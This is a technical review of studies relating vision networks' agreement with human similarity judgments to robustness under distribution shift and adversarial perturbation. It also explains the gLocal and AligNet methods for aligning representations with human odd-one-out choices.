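The correlation of $z^2$ with accuracy was 0.15 to 0.24 on ImageNet-A, 0.16 to 0.18 on ImageNet-R and 0.16 to 0.19 on ImageNet-Sketch, so $z^2$ explains at most about 6% of the variance in accuracy. Networks with unusually low agreement also have a high $z^2$, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean high agreement.

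The plain correlation between agreement and robustness is more relevant here. In an early analysis that corrected for ImageNet accuracy, it was 0.20 to 0.28 on ImageNet-A, 0.09 to 0.16 on ImageNet-R and 0.07 to 0.12 on ImageNet-Sketch. Agreement therefore explained at most 8% of the variance left unexplained by ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-A, and at most 3% on the other two sets. Most of these correlations are statistically significant, but with 491 networks even weak correlations can be. Many of the networks are also close variants of one another, such as several versions of each EfficientNet size, so there are fewer than 491 independent data points.

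The U shape probably has a simpler explanation than reversed answers. The test centres the U on the average network, while the theory centres it on 50% agreement, which may be a different point. The low-agreement side may also depend heavily on one family, the BEiT networks, which first learn by filling in hidden parts of images. All four BEiT networks in the comparison combined very low agreement with good few-shot learning, so they could make up most of the lowest group. A linear readout may reweight the features of a network like this so that it learns well despite its low raw agreement. The middle of the range probably contains many small or old networks that do poorly at everything, since agreement also has a weak U-shaped relation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

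Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that agreement is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. The networks with low agreement and good performance show that it isn't necessary. The evidence doesn't establish that it is often sufficient, because the networks with the highest agreement may be robust for another reason.

### Resistance to attacks

The comparison so far includes no actual attacks. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) ran a standard suite of four attacks on 118 networks, and on 144 in the final version. They used three very low attack strengths. The highest could change each colour value in a pixel by at most one step on the usual 256-level scale.

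The measures of agreement came from Brain-Score, a collection of tests that compare vision networks with brains and behaviour. The analysis used 105 benchmarks of three kinds: matches to brain recordings, matches to behaviour, and engineering tasks such as classifying corrupted pictures. The table gives the share of variance in accuracy under attack that the average score for each kind explained.

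| Average score on | Weakest attack | Middle | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering tasks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

Engineering tasks do best here, although most of them measure accuracy rather than agreement with people. A network that classifies more unaltered pictures correctly starts with higher accuracy, so it may remain more accurate under a weak attack even if it is no harder to fool. That advantage should shrink as the attacks get stronger, which is the pattern in the table. In the version with 118 networks, the highest shares were somewhat larger, at 13%, 7% and 27%.

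Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the average. Among the brain benchmarks, the best predictor under the strongest attack was how well a network matched responses to natural-looking textures in V2, an early visual area. Among the engineering benchmarks, the best predictors used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks that named the shape, as people usually do, resisted attacks better. Many of the behavioural benchmarks, however, correlated negatively with robustness under the stronger attacks. The brain benchmarks with the most negative correlations were typically based on fMRI, which measures brain activity through blood flow.

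Shape plausibly matters, since tiny changes to pixels can alter fine texture but hardly affect an object's outline. Still, 105 benchmarks at three attack strengths give 315 correlations, and some will be high by chance. Judging by the chart's scale, even the "strong" correlations seem to be only around 0.4, which would leave more than 80% of the variance unexplained.

The sample also included networks with adversarial training, which means they were trained on attacked images with the correct labels. If adversarial training makes networks both harder to fool and more reliant on shape, it would produce this correlation even if relying on shape did not itself improve robustness. When Hoak and colleagues mapped the networks by their benchmark scores, the robust ones formed a tight cluster. They take this as a sign that a specific kind of alignment leads to robustness, but the same cluster would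 appear if those networks simply shared a training method.

The study provides little information about similarity judgments in particular. One of the 105 benchmarks uses the THINGS choices, but Hoak and colleagues don't discuss it separately, and the other benchmarks can't be used in its place. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports that 69 measures of agreement correlated with one another at only 0.198 on average across 80 networks. In a comparison of 42 networks, odd-one-out accuracy was more closely related to matches with V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than to other measures of behaviour. A network that ranks among the most humanlike on one measure can therefore rank among the least humanlike on another.

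### Do attack-resistant networks see more as people do?

The relation can also be tested from the other side, by starting with networks that resist attacks and checking whether they agree with people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took this approach. They made new pictures on which robust networks disagree, as follows:

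1. They took four classifiers with adversarial training and paired them in all six possible ways.
2. For each pair they picked two of eight classes, such as lion and golden retriever, and assigned one class to each network.
3. A search procedure adjusted the input of an image generator until one network was confident that the picture showed a lion and the other was confident that it showed a golden retriever.
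4. They kept three pictures for each combination, 1,008 in total. Sixty people then saw the pictures with the two class names and chose one, so that each picture got ten answers.

The four networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target them, about the 50% expected from guessing. The majority answer among the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

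These scores are less bad than they sound, because the average across the four networks had to be 50%. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. A single network could still score far from 50%. In simulations where one network's predictions generated the simulated human answers, that network agreed with about 86% of them. So the result shows that none of the four was clearly more humanlike than the others.

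A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, compared with a noise ceiling of 85.9% to 88.1%. Two individual people agreed on 81.3% of the pictures on average, while a network and a person agreed on only 67.3%, so the gap doesn't come from comparing single networks with a group of people.

More robust networks did not agree more with people. The researchers tested whether two measures of agreement with people correlated with network size, ordinary accuracy or accuracy under attack. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With only 17 networks, a correlation needs to be nearly 0.5 to reach significance, so this doesn't rule out a moderate relation. All 17 also came from near the top of a robustness ranking, which makes any relation harder to detect. The study doesn't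 compare them with networks that had no adversarial training, so all 17 could still agree more with people than those networks do.

Reznik and colleagues attribute the gap to how adversarial training works. It trains a network to give the same answer for all images very close to each training photograph. It doesn't directly constrain where the boundary between lions and retrievers runs further away, where the generated pictures lie. Resistance to tiny changes therefore doesn't determine how a network arranges objects. However, the experiment tests this only indirectly, because people named objects instead of judging their similarity.

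Other studies do find that adversarial training brings networks closer to biological vision. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports that adversarially trained versions of CLIP matched human fMRI responses better than standard CLIP, including when scored with RSA. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, images derived from a robust network controlled the activity of neurons in monkey IT much better than images derived from a standard ResNet. IT is a late visual area important for recognising objects. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that the directions in image space that most affect a network's predictions are more stable in robust networks and fit the neurons' preferences better. But *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between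 ANN-based vision encoding models* reports that training for robustness made predictions of brain responses less accurate.

Most of these results can be reconciled if having adversarial training matters more than how robust it makes the network. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) found this pattern among 38 networks used to predict the responses of neurons in V4, a middle visual area, in monkeys. Robust networks often predicted responses to unfamiliar synthetic images substantially better than ordinary ones, but their degree of robustness did not predict how well they did. The comparison among 17 robust networks could have detected only an effect of the degree of robustness.

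### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

Because accurate networks tend to do well on shifted images too, some researchers use effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. They fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the ordinary ones, and then calculate

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

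Suppose networks with 75% accuracy on ImageNet usually get 40% on ImageNet-R, and those with 85% usually get 52%. A network that scores 75% and 46% has an effective robustness of 6 points, while one that scores 85% and 50% has −2 points. The second network still makes fewer mistakes on ImageNet-R, so an engineer might well prefer it. Effective robustness is more useful for testing whether humanlike similarities help, because it removes the advantage of being more accurate on ImageNet.

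Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, related this measure to brain data for 70 networks trained on ImageNet. They used RSA to compare each network with fMRI recordings from early visual areas (V1 and V2) and later ones (V4 and IT), made while people looked at natural or synthetic images. Networks that matched the early areas better were more robust to shifts in texture, whichever images people had seen. For the later areas, a better match correlated with robustness only when people had seen synthetic images. The conference abstract doesn't give the size of these correlations.

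The result for the later areas is more surprising, since these areas are closer to recognising objects. Natural photographs may be too easy to reveal differences between the networks. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* reports that, in predicting fMRI responses, AlexNet and a ViT differed by at most 10 percentage points of explained variance on natural images but by up to 25 on synthetic ones. If the same holds for similarity judgments, ratings of clear photographs could miss differences between networks that matter for robustness.

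Ren and Bashivan also used synthetic images but found no such link. Accuracy on common OOD benchmarks did not predict how well a network generalized to V4 responses to these images. They used existing recordings from single sites in monkeys, fitted a regression instead of using RSA, and measured accuracy instead of effective robustness, any of which could explain the difference.

These results don't establish that networks with higher odd-one-out accuracy are more robust. Odd-one-out accuracy is weakly correlated with matching V1, and matching V1 with robustness to texture shifts, but two properties can each be weakly correlated with a third and not with each other. Choksi and colleagues did not measure similarity judgments, so someone would have to test the relation directly.

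### Agreement on mistakes

Another measure of agreement, error consistency, measures how much a network and a person get the same pictures wrong. A score of 0 means no more overlap than their accuracies would produce by chance, and 1 means a perfect match. Greater robustness can reduce error consistency, because a network that recognises pictures people can't recognise doesn't share their mistakes on those pictures. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, point out that a network needs roughly human accuracy to reach the highest error consistency, and networks now outperform people on some kinds of corruption.

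Wolff and colleagues also raised a CLIP network's error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37 by blurring the test pictures, without retraining the network. People had seen each picture for only a fifth of a second, and they are less sensitive to fine detail in such brief views, so the blurred pictures were closer to what they saw. Agreement on mistakes can therefore depend on the input as well as on the network's representations.

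In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped distorted pictures by how much they lowered people's accuracy. The ranking of different kinds of network by similarity to people changed between mild and severe distortions, although networks trained on images and text were consistently among the closest. None came near the level of agreement between two people.

### What else could produce the correlation

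Agreement and robustness could be reliably correlated because something else affects both, and training data is the most obvious candidate. For example, 20 networks could all have 80% accuracy on ImageNet. Ten of them might have learned only from ImageNet, match about 45% of human odd-one-out choices, and get about 40% right on ImageNet-R. The other ten might have learned from a much broader collection of images, match about 52% of the choices, and get about 55% right. Even if agreement and robustness were unrelated within each group, they would be strongly correlated across all 20 networks. Correcting for ImageNet accuracy wouldn't change the correlation, because every network has the same accuracy. Measuring effective robustness instead wouldn't remove it either, since the second group is more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

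A common cause doesn't need to be strong to produce correlations of the size researchers have found. If the breadth of the training data had a correlation of 0.5 with agreement and 0.5 with robustness, and nothing else connected agreement to robustness, the two would correlate at $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. That is about as high as the correlations between agreement and robustness on ImageNet-A across the 491 networks.

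There is good evidence that training data affects agreement. As described earlier, broader training data raises agreement with the THINGS choices, especially after a linear transform. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the variety of a network's "visual diet" was the most consistent influence on how well it matched brains, while very different architectures did about equally well. Data also seems to affect robustness. According to Wolff and colleagues, very large networks trained on huge and varied datasets had the best combined results for shape bias, error consistency and OOD accuracy until generative models overtook them.

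The 491 networks differ in this way. Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe all of them as trained on the standard ImageNet, but their list includes some that were first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K and others that were first trained on Instagram photographs. They observe that training on ImageNet-21K first and distillation, where a network learns to reproduce another's outputs, each seem to improve both agreement and few-shot learning. Their correction for ImageNet accuracy removes only the part of these effects that shows up in ImageNet accuracy.

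The main comparisons differ in what they control for:

| Study | Agreement with | Ordinary accuracy | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sucholutsky and Griffiths | Similarity ratings | Corrected in the correlations, not in the groups of five | Not controlled |
| Hoak and colleagues | Brain, behaviour and engineering benchmarks | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Reznik and colleagues | Choices between two categories | Tested separately | Not controlled for the 17 networks |
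| Choksi and colleagues | fMRI recordings | Removed by effective robustness | All trained on ImageNet |

Only Choksi and colleagues deal with both problems, and they measured agreement with brains rather than with similarity judgments. Even networks that learned from the same photographs can differ in their training objective or in how engineers altered the photographs during training, and either difference could affect both robustness and agreement with people. For example, *Real-World Unsupervised Models Generalize to Predict Brain Responses to Out-of-Distribution Stimuli* reports that networks trained without labels on real-world data predicted brain responses better than supervised networks did, but the objective and the data may both have contributed.

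Comparing networks within one family removes many of these differences, and in those comparisons the link is often absent. In the networks Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested, deeper ResNets agreed more with people but were no better at few-shot learning. Deeper versions of ResNet-RS, a later ResNet with a different training recipe, were better at few-shot learning but did not agree more with people. Larger Swin Transformers, a type of ViT, improved on both. If agreement were the main cause of better few-shot learning, the two should have risen together in the ResNets. These observations are informal, cover only a handful of networks, and concern few-shot learning rather than distribution shift. But they fit the idea that several features of training affect agreement and few-shot learning separately.

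Deliberately changing a network's agreement with people gives better evidence of a causal link than any of the correlations. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers trained networks to match recordings from monkey IT. The networks became more resistant to adversarial attacks, and their behaviour became more like people's. However, unlike judgments of clear photographs, neural recordings may contain information about how vision copes with small changes.

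## How can a network be trained to match human similarity judgments?

Researchers can make a network match human similarity judgments more closely either by freezing its weights and fitting a transform to its representations, or by changing the weights. In both cases they want to correct the global structure of the representations without spoiling the local structure. Global structure is how broad groups lie relative to one another, such as whether lizards are nearer to dogs than to ferns. Local structure is which images lie closest to each other, such as photographs of the same kind of lizard.

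Ordinary training shapes a network's local structure but does little to shape its global structure, because it doesn't reward a classifier for placing related classes near each other. The human choices in THINGS were made on random triplets, so they mostly show how people arrange broad groups. Fitting a network to these choices can easily improve its global structure but ruin its local structure.

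### One weight per feature

The oldest method changes only how much each feature counts. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, used people's similarity ratings for six sets of 120 pictures. They gave each feature $k$ of a frozen network a weight $w_k$. If $f_{ik}$ is the value of that feature for picture $i$, the predicted similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ is

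$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}.$$

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary dot product. Linear regression finds the weights, using one predictor, $f_{ik}f_{jk}$, for each feature. The best network, VGG, has 4,096 features and each set has only 7,140 pairs, so the regression also penalizes large weights.

Averaged over the six sets, reweighting raised the share of variance in the ratings that VGG explained from about 37% to 68%. The share rose only to 49% when the test used new pictures, not just new pairs. In a further experiment, people learned new categories of pictures more easily when the researchers had formed the categories from the reweighted similarities instead of the raw ones, which suggests that the weights captured more than the ratings themselves.

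In all 30 combinations, weights fitted to one set predicted another set's ratings worse than the raw features did. For example, weights from the animal set explained 2% of the variance in the furniture ratings, while the raw features explained 19%. Peterson and colleagues report much higher scores, 53% to 63%, when they fitted the weights to five sets and tested them on the sixth. Those scores are doubtful because, for fruits and vegetables, they exceed both the score of weights fitted to the same set's ratings and the reported reliability of the ratings.

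Some weights could be negative, in which case no rescaling of the features gives the same similarities. Such a model can predict ratings, but it doesn't produce a new representation that a readout could use. The full matrix $W$ from the odd-one-out studies does produce one, because it maps each representation $x$ to $Wx$.

### What a fit to THINGS throws away

In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) call the version with the usual penalty on large entries of $W$ the naive transform. It minimizes

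$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \lambda \|W\|_F^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}$ is, as before, the average of $-\log p$ over people's THINGS choices, and $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$. (This and all later versions also fit an offset $b$, so the new representation is $Wx + b$.) For CLIP ViT-L/14, it raised odd-one-out accuracy from 46.7% to 60.1%. But the average accuracy of readouts trained on five examples per class fell from 67.7% to 47.6%.

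The penalty explains much of the damage. Suppose one feature encodes whether a dog is facing left or right. THINGS has one photograph per object, and its triplets rarely include two dogs, so the feature's weight has almost no effect on the predicted choices. The penalty then shrinks the weight towards zero, which removes the difference from the representation. The same happens to every feature that separates similar things, so most of the fine detail is lost. The photographs that became neighbours under the naive transform suggest that it discarded pose, colour and the number of objects.

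They also measured the loss directly by checking whether each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set had the same closest neighbor before and after the transform. With the naive transform, only 12.2% did.

### gLocal keeps each image's neighbours

gLocal, the method that paper introduced, changes the objective in two ways. The first is a different penalty. Instead of pulling $W$ towards zero, it pulls $W$ towards a multiple of the identity matrix, $cI$, which would leave all the cosine similarities as they were. The best multiple is easy to find. Only the diagonal entries of $W - cI$ depend on $c$, and $\sum_j (W_{jj} - c)^2$ is smallest when $c$ is the average of the diagonal entries, $\bar{w}$. The penalty is therefore

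$$\lambda \|W - \bar{w} I\|_F^2.$$

With this penalty, a feature that the human choices don't involve keeps an average weight instead of losing it. With the penalty alone, 73.7% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour.

The second change adds a term for the neighbours themselves. Take an image $i$ and its cosine similarities $s_{ij}$ to all $m-1$ other images. A softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1:

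$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}.$$

Let $\tilde{p}_{ij}$ be the same shares after the transform. The local loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = -\frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \tilde{p}_{ij},$$

which is smallest when the shares haven't changed.

The loss is much more sensitive to close neighbours than to distant images. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.9 to another dog, 0.5 to a cat and 0.1 to a car, and $\tau$ is 0.1. Their shares are about 98%, 2% and 0.03%. If the transform lowers the car's similarity from 0.1 to −0.5, the photograph's part of the loss rises by less than 0.002. If it swaps the similarities of the other dog and the cat, the loss rises by about 3.9.

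The full gLocal objective is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \lambda \|W - \bar{w} I\|_F^2.$$

The researchers calculated the local loss on ImageNet photographs, which need no human judgments, and got the best agreement with $\alpha = 0.1$. The share of photographs that kept their nearest neighbour rose to 76.3%. The local loss added only 2.6 points to this share, so most of the improvement came from the different penalty.

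Some cosine distances between THINGS objects in CLIP ViT-L/14 show how the two transforms differ:

| Pair | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry, scrambled egg | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.40 |
| Otter, rhinoceros | 0.33 | 0.007 | 0.46 |
| Cat, traffic light | 0.29 | 1.38 | 0.98 |

In the original network, an otter is further from a rhinoceros than a cat is from a traffic light. Both transforms correct this, but the naive one puts the otter and the rhinoceros at almost the same point. The gLocal transform keeps them clearly distinct, at less than half the distance between the cat and the traffic light.

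The gLocal transform makes most of its correction in a few directions. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the gLocal representations resembled the naive transform's in the ten directions along which they varied most, and were more like the original network's in the other 758. The gLocal transform's agreement with human judgments on THINGS was 60.05%, only slightly below the naive transform's 60.13%.

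### AligNet builds a teacher

A linear transform can only reweight and mix features that a network already has. That is enough to bring CLIP to 60%, but the ViTs trained to classify ImageNet fall short, and the base-sized one, ViT-B, reaches only 45.5% even with a careful fit. Improving these ViTs further requires changing their weights, but THINGS has too few photographs to train them on safely.

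AligNet gets around this with a teacher network. Muttenthaler and colleagues made the teacher by fitting a linear transform to one strong network, used it to label millions of new triplets, and then trained student networks on those labels.

They started by turning people's choices into probabilities with VICE, which, as described earlier, learns a mean and a standard deviation for each object and dimension. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, begin with the assumption that each value $x$ comes from one of two distributions centred on zero, a narrow "spike" or a wide "slab":

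$$p(x) = \pi\, \mathcal{N}(x; 0, \sigma_{\text{spike}}^2) + (1-\pi)\, \mathcal{N}(x; 0, \sigma_{\text{slab}}^2).$$

This keeps most values near zero but lets the rest be large. An object's standard deviations shrink when the choices provide good evidence about it.

The target for each pair, $p^*$, is its average probability over 50 random draws from the fitted distributions, with negative values set to zero. When there is little evidence, the draws vary more and the average moves towards an even split.

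The teacher is SigLIP So400m, whose representations have 1,152 numbers. Its transform minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \sum_{\text{pairs}} p^*_s \log \frac{p^*_s}{q_s} \;+\; \lambda \|W - \bar{w} I\|_F^2,$$

where $q_s$ contains the probabilities from the transformed network and the inner sum runs over the three pairs in triplet $s$. The fraction inside the logarithm makes this a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. Suppose VICE gives 60%, 30% and 10% for some triplet, and the transformed network gives the same. The divergence is zero, so the triplet no longer affects the fit. If the researchers had used a single person's choice as the target, the same triplet would keep pushing the winning pair towards 100%.

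The offset $b$ has a use too. Writing out the similarity gives

$$(Wx_i + b)\cdot(Wx_j + b) = (Wx_i)\cdot(Wx_j) + b \cdot Wx_i + b \cdot Wx_j + b \cdot b.$$

The last term is the same for all pairs and cancels in the softmax. The two middle terms give each image its own score, and an image with a low score is more likely to be the odd one out, whatever the other two images are.

This objective has the gLocal penalty but no local loss, so the fit needs no extra photographs. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, it works about as well as gLocal in later recognition tasks and predicts people's uncertainty at least as well. This transform raised SigLIP's accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7% on THINGS and from 50.2% to 68.0% on the coarse triplets of Levels. Accuracy on the other Levels triplets improved much less, from 90.4% to 93.1% on class-boundary triplets and from 57.3% to 58.9% on fine ones.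 One would expect a small gain on fine triplets from a fit to random triplets.

### Ten million new triplets

The teacher can judge any photograph, so the researchers applied it to all 1,281,167 images in ImageNet's training set. They then had to decide which triplets to use. A random triplet nearly always contains three unrelated things, as in THINGS. To get more informative ones, they did the following:

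1. They sorted the teacher's representations into 500 clusters with $k$-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of 500 centres and moves the centres until the assignments settle. They chose the number 500 by checking where further clusters stopped making the groups much tighter.
2. For each triplet, they drew two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. They computed the teacher's three similarities and kept the probabilities for all three pairs, not just the winning pair.

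They drew ten million triplets, because more brought no further benefit. An average photograph appears in about 23 of them.

The clusters do not use ImageNet's labels, so the method would also work on unlabelled photographs. Drawing two images from one labelled class and one from another gave practically the same one-shot accuracy as using the clusters, and purely random triplets did clearly worse. Both the probabilities and the clusters come from the transformed teacher, so the human data influence the students through both.

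### One triplet through the loss

A student is a network that already has its own training, such as ViT-B or DINOv2. Fine-tuning continues that training with a new objective, and all of the student's weights can change. For a batch of $B$ triplets, the AligNet objective is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{\text{pairs}} p_s \log\frac{p_s}{q_s} \;+\; \lambda\|\theta^* - \theta\|_2^2,$$

where $p_s$ contains the teacher's probabilities, $q_s$ the student's, $\theta$ the student's current weights and $\theta^*$ its weights before fine-tuning.

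Lampinen and Greff give the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, while most vision models pick the cat, probably because of similar backgrounds and textures. Suppose the teacher and a student assign these similarities (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | Teacher similarity | Teacher probability | Student similarity | Student probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
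| Fox, cat | 2.0 | 71% | 100 | 27% |
| Fox, starfish | 0.5 | 16% | 160 | 49% |
| Cat, starfish | 0.3 | 13% | 90 | 24% |

The two networks' dot products are on different scales, so each needs its own temperature. The researchers used 1 for the teacher and found by trial that 100 worked best for the students. The student's exponents here are therefore 1.0, 1.6 and 0.9. With a temperature of 1, the same student would give the fox and the starfish a probability of almost 100%, and the loss would be very large.

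The loss for this triplet is

$$0.71 \log\frac{0.71}{0.27} + 0.16\log\frac{0.16}{0.49} + 0.13\log\frac{0.13}{0.24} \approx 0.43.$$

Training adjusts each similarity in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities. The probability for the fox and the cat is 44 percentage points too low, so their similarity goes up. The probability for the fox and the starfish is 33 points too high and that for the cat and the starfish is 11 points too high, so those similarities go down. If further training brings the three similarities to 150, 90 and 70, the student's probabilities become 50%, 27% and 22%. The starfish is now the student's odd one out, and the loss has dropped to 0.09.

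The loss reaches zero when the student's similarities are 200, 50 and 30, or any other three numbers with the same differences. The student therefore only has to arrange the images in a similar way to the teacher, not copy its representations. It couldn't copy them directly anyway, because ViT-B has 768 features and the teacher has 1,152. The loss also doesn't push the probability of the fox-cat pair above 71%, so the student learns how clear-cut each triplet is.

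The penalty on $\theta^* - \theta$ plays the same role for the whole network as the scaled identity does for $W$. It pulls each weight towards its starting value, so a weight moves far only if that clearly improves the match with the teacher. Ordinary weight decay would instead pull every weight towards zero, including those that support fine distinctions the triplets don't test.

### How far agreement rises

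On THINGS, every student scored close to the teacher or slightly above it. The table compares fine-tuning with a linear transform of the frozen student, fitted the same way as the teacher's.

| Network | Original | Linear transform | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 39.3% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| ViT-B | 34.9% | 45.5% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | 34.8% | 44.4% | 60.8% |
| CapPa | 40.6% | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| DINOv1 | 46.8% | 56.8% | 60.6% |
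| DINOv2 | 51.2% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP, base version | 43.2% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

ViT-B's agreement with human judgments rose from 5% to 81% of the distance between chance and the noise ceiling. The student's gain over a linear transform depends on its earlier training. The gain is 15 points for ViT-B but only about one point for SigLIP and CapPa, which learned from images and text and presumably already had most of the features people use. For those two, a linear transform achieves nearly all of the agreement with a fraction of the compute.

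A network doesn't need pretraining to agree with human judgments on THINGS. A ViT-B trained from random weights on only AligNet triplets scored nearly as well as the pretrained models, although it was much worse at recognising objects from one example. So a network can have high odd-one-out accuracy and still capture detail poorly, much as with the naive transform.

Agreement also rose on similarity data from other people and tasks. ViT-B's rank correlation with the multi-arrangement data rose from 0.06 to 0.75 on the 118 photographs of Cichy and colleagues and from 0.05 to 0.66 on the pictures of King and colleagues. The 118 photographs come from ImageNet, so the student may have trained on some of them, but not on anyone's judgments of them. ViT-B's correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.70 on the mixed set of Peterson and colleagues, and its average on their five single-category sets rose from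 0.23 to 0.45, while DINOv1's average on those five sets stayed at 0.47. The clearest gains within a category were for animals and cars. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect this is because these objects are more common in THINGS than fruits, vegetables and furniture.

The Levels scores, given here before and after fine-tuning, break the improvement down by type of triplet:

| Network | Coarse | Fine | Class-boundary |
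|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
| CapPa | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| SigLIP, base version | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |

Scores on coarse triplets improved most, as expected if standard training mainly gets global structure wrong. ViT-L went from the lowest coarse score to the highest. Class-boundary scores had little room to rise, except those of CapPa and SigLIP.

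The gains on fine triplets are more surprising, because the THINGS choices contain little information about fine distinctions. Every student did better on fine triplets than the teacher, which scored 58.9%. The researchers suggest that the students combine coarse structure from people with fine structure the teacher had from its own training. That would explain the large gains for the ViTs but not why the students beat the teacher. Perhaps the students also keep useful fine distinctions of their own. DINOv1 had the best fine score before fine-tuning, and a linear transform lowered it to 60.9% while AligNet left it unchanged.

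### Uncertainty and response times

A student that copies the teacher's probabilities should be uncertain about the same triplets as people are. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues correlated the entropy of a network's probabilities with people's response times on Levels. People's median response time was 2.0 seconds for class-boundary triplets, 3.1 for fine ones and 3.3 for coarse ones.

Before fine-tuning, the rank correlation between entropy and response time ranged from −0.01 to 0.18 on coarse triplets, 0.05 to 0.16 on fine ones, and 0.21 to 0.43 on class-boundary ones. Fine-tuning raised it for every student on every type of triplet. The size of the rise on coarse triplets is unclear, because the paper's main text gives a correlation of 0.48 to 0.51 after fine-tuning, while the supplement gives close to 0.4 for coarse triplets and close to 0.5 for class-boundary ones. By either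 figure, the networks' uncertainty on coarse triplets was nearly unrelated to people's hesitation before fine-tuning and moderately related to it afterward.

Disagreement among the five people who judged each triplet correlated with their response times at 0.33 for coarse triplets, 0.36 for fine ones and 0.44 for class-boundary ones. The fine-tuned networks thus seem to predict hesitation about as well as human disagreement does. The comparison favours the networks, though, because the measure of human disagreement is crude. Five answers can split in only five ways (all the same, four to one, and so on), while the networks' entropy varies continuously.

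### How the categories move

To see what fine-tuning had changed, the researchers measured the distances between pairs of ImageNet photographs before and after it. Distances tend to grow overall during training, so they expressed each change relative to all the others, in standard deviations. These are the averages for ViT-B, calculated from the paper's regression results, with examples from Lampinen and Greff:

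| Relation between the two photographs | Example | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Same narrow category | Two golden retrievers | −1.73 |
| Same everyday category | A poodle and a golden retriever | −1.51 |
| Same broad category | An owl and a poodle | −0.75 |
| Different broad categories | A truck and an owl | +0.40 |

The closer two things were in the hierarchy, the more their representations moved together, although the objective does not include a hierarchy. The choice of triplets partly explains this, since two of the three images always share a cluster and are usually the closest pair according to the teacher. The lizards that were near plants in ViT-B's representation space moved towards other animals. Living things drew together more than non-living things did, and the two groups moved apart.

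The change is also visible in the directions along which the representations vary most. Before fine-tuning, a plot of the first two directions for an ImageNet classifier showed the categories mixed together. Afterwards, animals and food each formed a group, clearly apart from furniture, clothing and musical instruments. Four student networks that had started with very different arrangements ended up with similar ones.

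The reorganization is greater in the network's later layers, which makes sense because the loss applies only to the final representation. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the first five layers on BAPPS, a dataset of distorted image patches, the scores changed by less than two points.

The gLocal study found a similar pattern with a linear transform. Broad categories generally moved apart, with some sensible exceptions: food and drink moved closer together, and animals moved away from plants less than from anything else.

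### Why not train on THINGS directly?

A network can also be fine-tuned directly on the 4.7 million human answers in the enlarged THINGS dataset, without building a teacher to label ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this on DINOv1 and SigLIP, with many different learning rates and strengths of regularization. They then fitted a readout on one labelled photograph per ImageNet class. Accuracy was almost always lower than before fine-tuning, and consistently lower than AligNet's.

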